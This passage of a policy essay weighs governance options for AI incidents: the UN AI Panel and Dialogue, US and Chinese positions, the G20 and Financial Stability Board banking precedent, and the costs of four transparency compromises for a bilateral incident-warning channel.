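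At a discussion that Brookings and a European think tank held later that month, several participants thought Geneva had given developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract. Participants also pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. During a review in the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies.

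On the three questions, the UN does well on participation and reasonably well on procedure, but it is too early to judge results. It could not host an incident channel in its present form. An incident would happen, on average, about six months before the next Dialogue, and the command-network intrusion falls outside the mandate. The Panel could usefully study past incidents, but it assesses existing research, so someone else would have to publish the facts first.

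### "Globalist regulation"

The UN General Assembly approved the Panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Six months earlier, the Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote. The February vote is an example of majority rule in Scharpf's sense and shows the limits of majority rule, because the 117 countries can commission a report about American systems but can't make the United States act on it.

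The United States hasn't left the UN process, but the White House science adviser it sent to Geneva was much less senior than the ministers many other countries sent. The adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. President Trump stated the American position more bluntly in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

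His objection doesn't apply to the Panel or the Dialogue as they stand, since neither can regulate. But Washington may reasonably worry that they could lead to regulation. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a climate treaty two years later. An incident channel is less of a concern, because two governments can warn each other without giving authority to an international body.

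China says the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, but it hasn't relied on the UN alone. In July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and said the organization was more about optics than clear commitments. In September China also accepted the bilateral channel. It seems to care more about having the UN write general rules than about sending urgent warnings through it.

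Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested taking the American and Chinese agreement on human control of nuclear weapons first to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the UN. The same order could work for a definition of an AI incident, which two governments could test on real cases before others adopted it. Russia's resistance to the nuclear wording suggests that bringing in other governments could be slow, and some states will object to a text they did not help draft.

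### How the G20 handled the banks

Governments have already tried a system in which experts from a limited group of countries prepare rules and leaders endorse them. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 leaders turned a smaller forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Its members decide by consensus, and their standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

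In November 2011 the FSB published its first list of banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, with 29 names, and the G20 leaders endorsed its standards for closing a failing bank without a public rescue. In 2015 the leaders endorsed a rule on how much loss the largest banks must be able to absorb before taxpayers have to help. That rule took full effect in most countries in 2022. With a deadline and political support from the leaders, the experts wrote rules specific enough for a national regulator to apply.

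The results were weaker in a real emergency. When Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the list, was failing in March 2023, the Swiss government chose a merger with UBS over the resolution plan experts had prepared. The FSB later concluded that the plan could have worked. Ministers who have endorsed a procedure may still abandon it under pressure, which is a reason for leaders to rehearse an AI procedure as well as approve it.

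Critics of the FSB mainly object to its membership. South Africa is the only African country on the board, though banks and borrowers across the continent feel the effects of its standards. In 2011 the FSB publicly named Libya and Venezuela, neither of which was a member, as uncooperative on sharing financial information. Since 2011 the FSB has consulted about 70 other jurisdictions through its regional groups, but these groups don't take the decisions.

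A bank may be a small part of its foreign parent's business and still hold much of a poor country's savings. The committees that plan for the parent's failure often leave that country out because the bank matters little to the group. In 2015 the FSB issued guidance on how these committees should share information with the countries they exclude. The same problem could arise with an AI agent if a small country's hospitals depended on it but its developer, in A, regarded them as a minor market.

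The FSB precedent works best for the regular dialogue. Specialists from a few countries could write a definition and a reporting form, other states could comment, and the G20 leaders could then endorse them. The precedent would do little for an urgent warning, since the FSB took years to finish its main standards. Leaders also bring other disputes to their meetings. In November 2025, Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20 summit, after a quarrel that had nothing to do with financial stability.

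### What four compromises would cost

An arrangement between two governments can still give others some protection and influence. The drawbacks below apply if the two governments keep control of the channel itself.

| Compromise | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify affected third states | Little, if the message goes out in parallel | Moderate; each recipient could leak |
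| Publish reports afterwards | None during the incident | Low to moderate, depending on the delay and what officials remove |
| Legislative review | None afterwards; potentially days if approval must come first | Low in a closed committee, high in a public hearing |
| Observer seats | Little in regular meetings, serious during an incident | High, unless observers attend only some sessions |

*Notifying third states* has the best precedent. The convention that followed Chernobyl requires a government to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the states that a nuclear accident has affected or may affect. In the earlier example, telling three more governments would raise the chance of a leak from 4% to about 10%. The sender can reduce the harm from a leak by giving third states only what they need to protect themselves, such as the addresses to block, and leaving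 out A and B's exchanges. That information would have been enough for Services Australia to close its portal. Sharing safely is harder with the test finding, because a description of the danger may help someone cause it, and a third state may have no laboratory able to use the details safely.

Civil aviation accounts for itself by *publishing reports afterwards*. Its international rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and, if possible, a public final report within a year. The two governments could follow a similar timetable, remove details that would help attackers, and publish yearly totals of warnings sent, time taken and cases escalated. This would give the UN Panel some evidence to study. Officials who expect publication may write more guardedly, making the warnings less useful. Publishing a separate report and keeping the original messages confidential would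 reduce this effect.

*Legislative review* should mostly take place before and after an incident. If Congress had to approve each message, the hospital breach would be over before members could meet. Legislators can decide in advance which facts officials may share and how long officials may suspend a company's product, then question them in private afterward about how they used those powers. American law already lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. China's legislature rarely challenges the executive, so Beijing might learn more from American hearings than Washington would from Chinese ones. That is a reason to hold some American hearings behind closed doors.

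*Observer seats* would give outsiders the most insight but cause the most difficulty. Xiao argues that experts need places to disagree openly without political or professional consequences, and a room with observers may not be one. The Center for American Progress proposes a working group that includes companies and independent safety groups, and says Washington would want to consult allies before setting up joint mechanisms with Beijing. Such a group could discuss test methods with observers present and leave incident calls to the officials on duty. The two governments would still have to agree on whom to invite, and Washington would probably prefer an ally while Beijing would probably prefer a member of its new organisation. Members of the UN Panel might be acceptable to both because they don't represent governments, but the United States would first have to drop its objection to the Panel.
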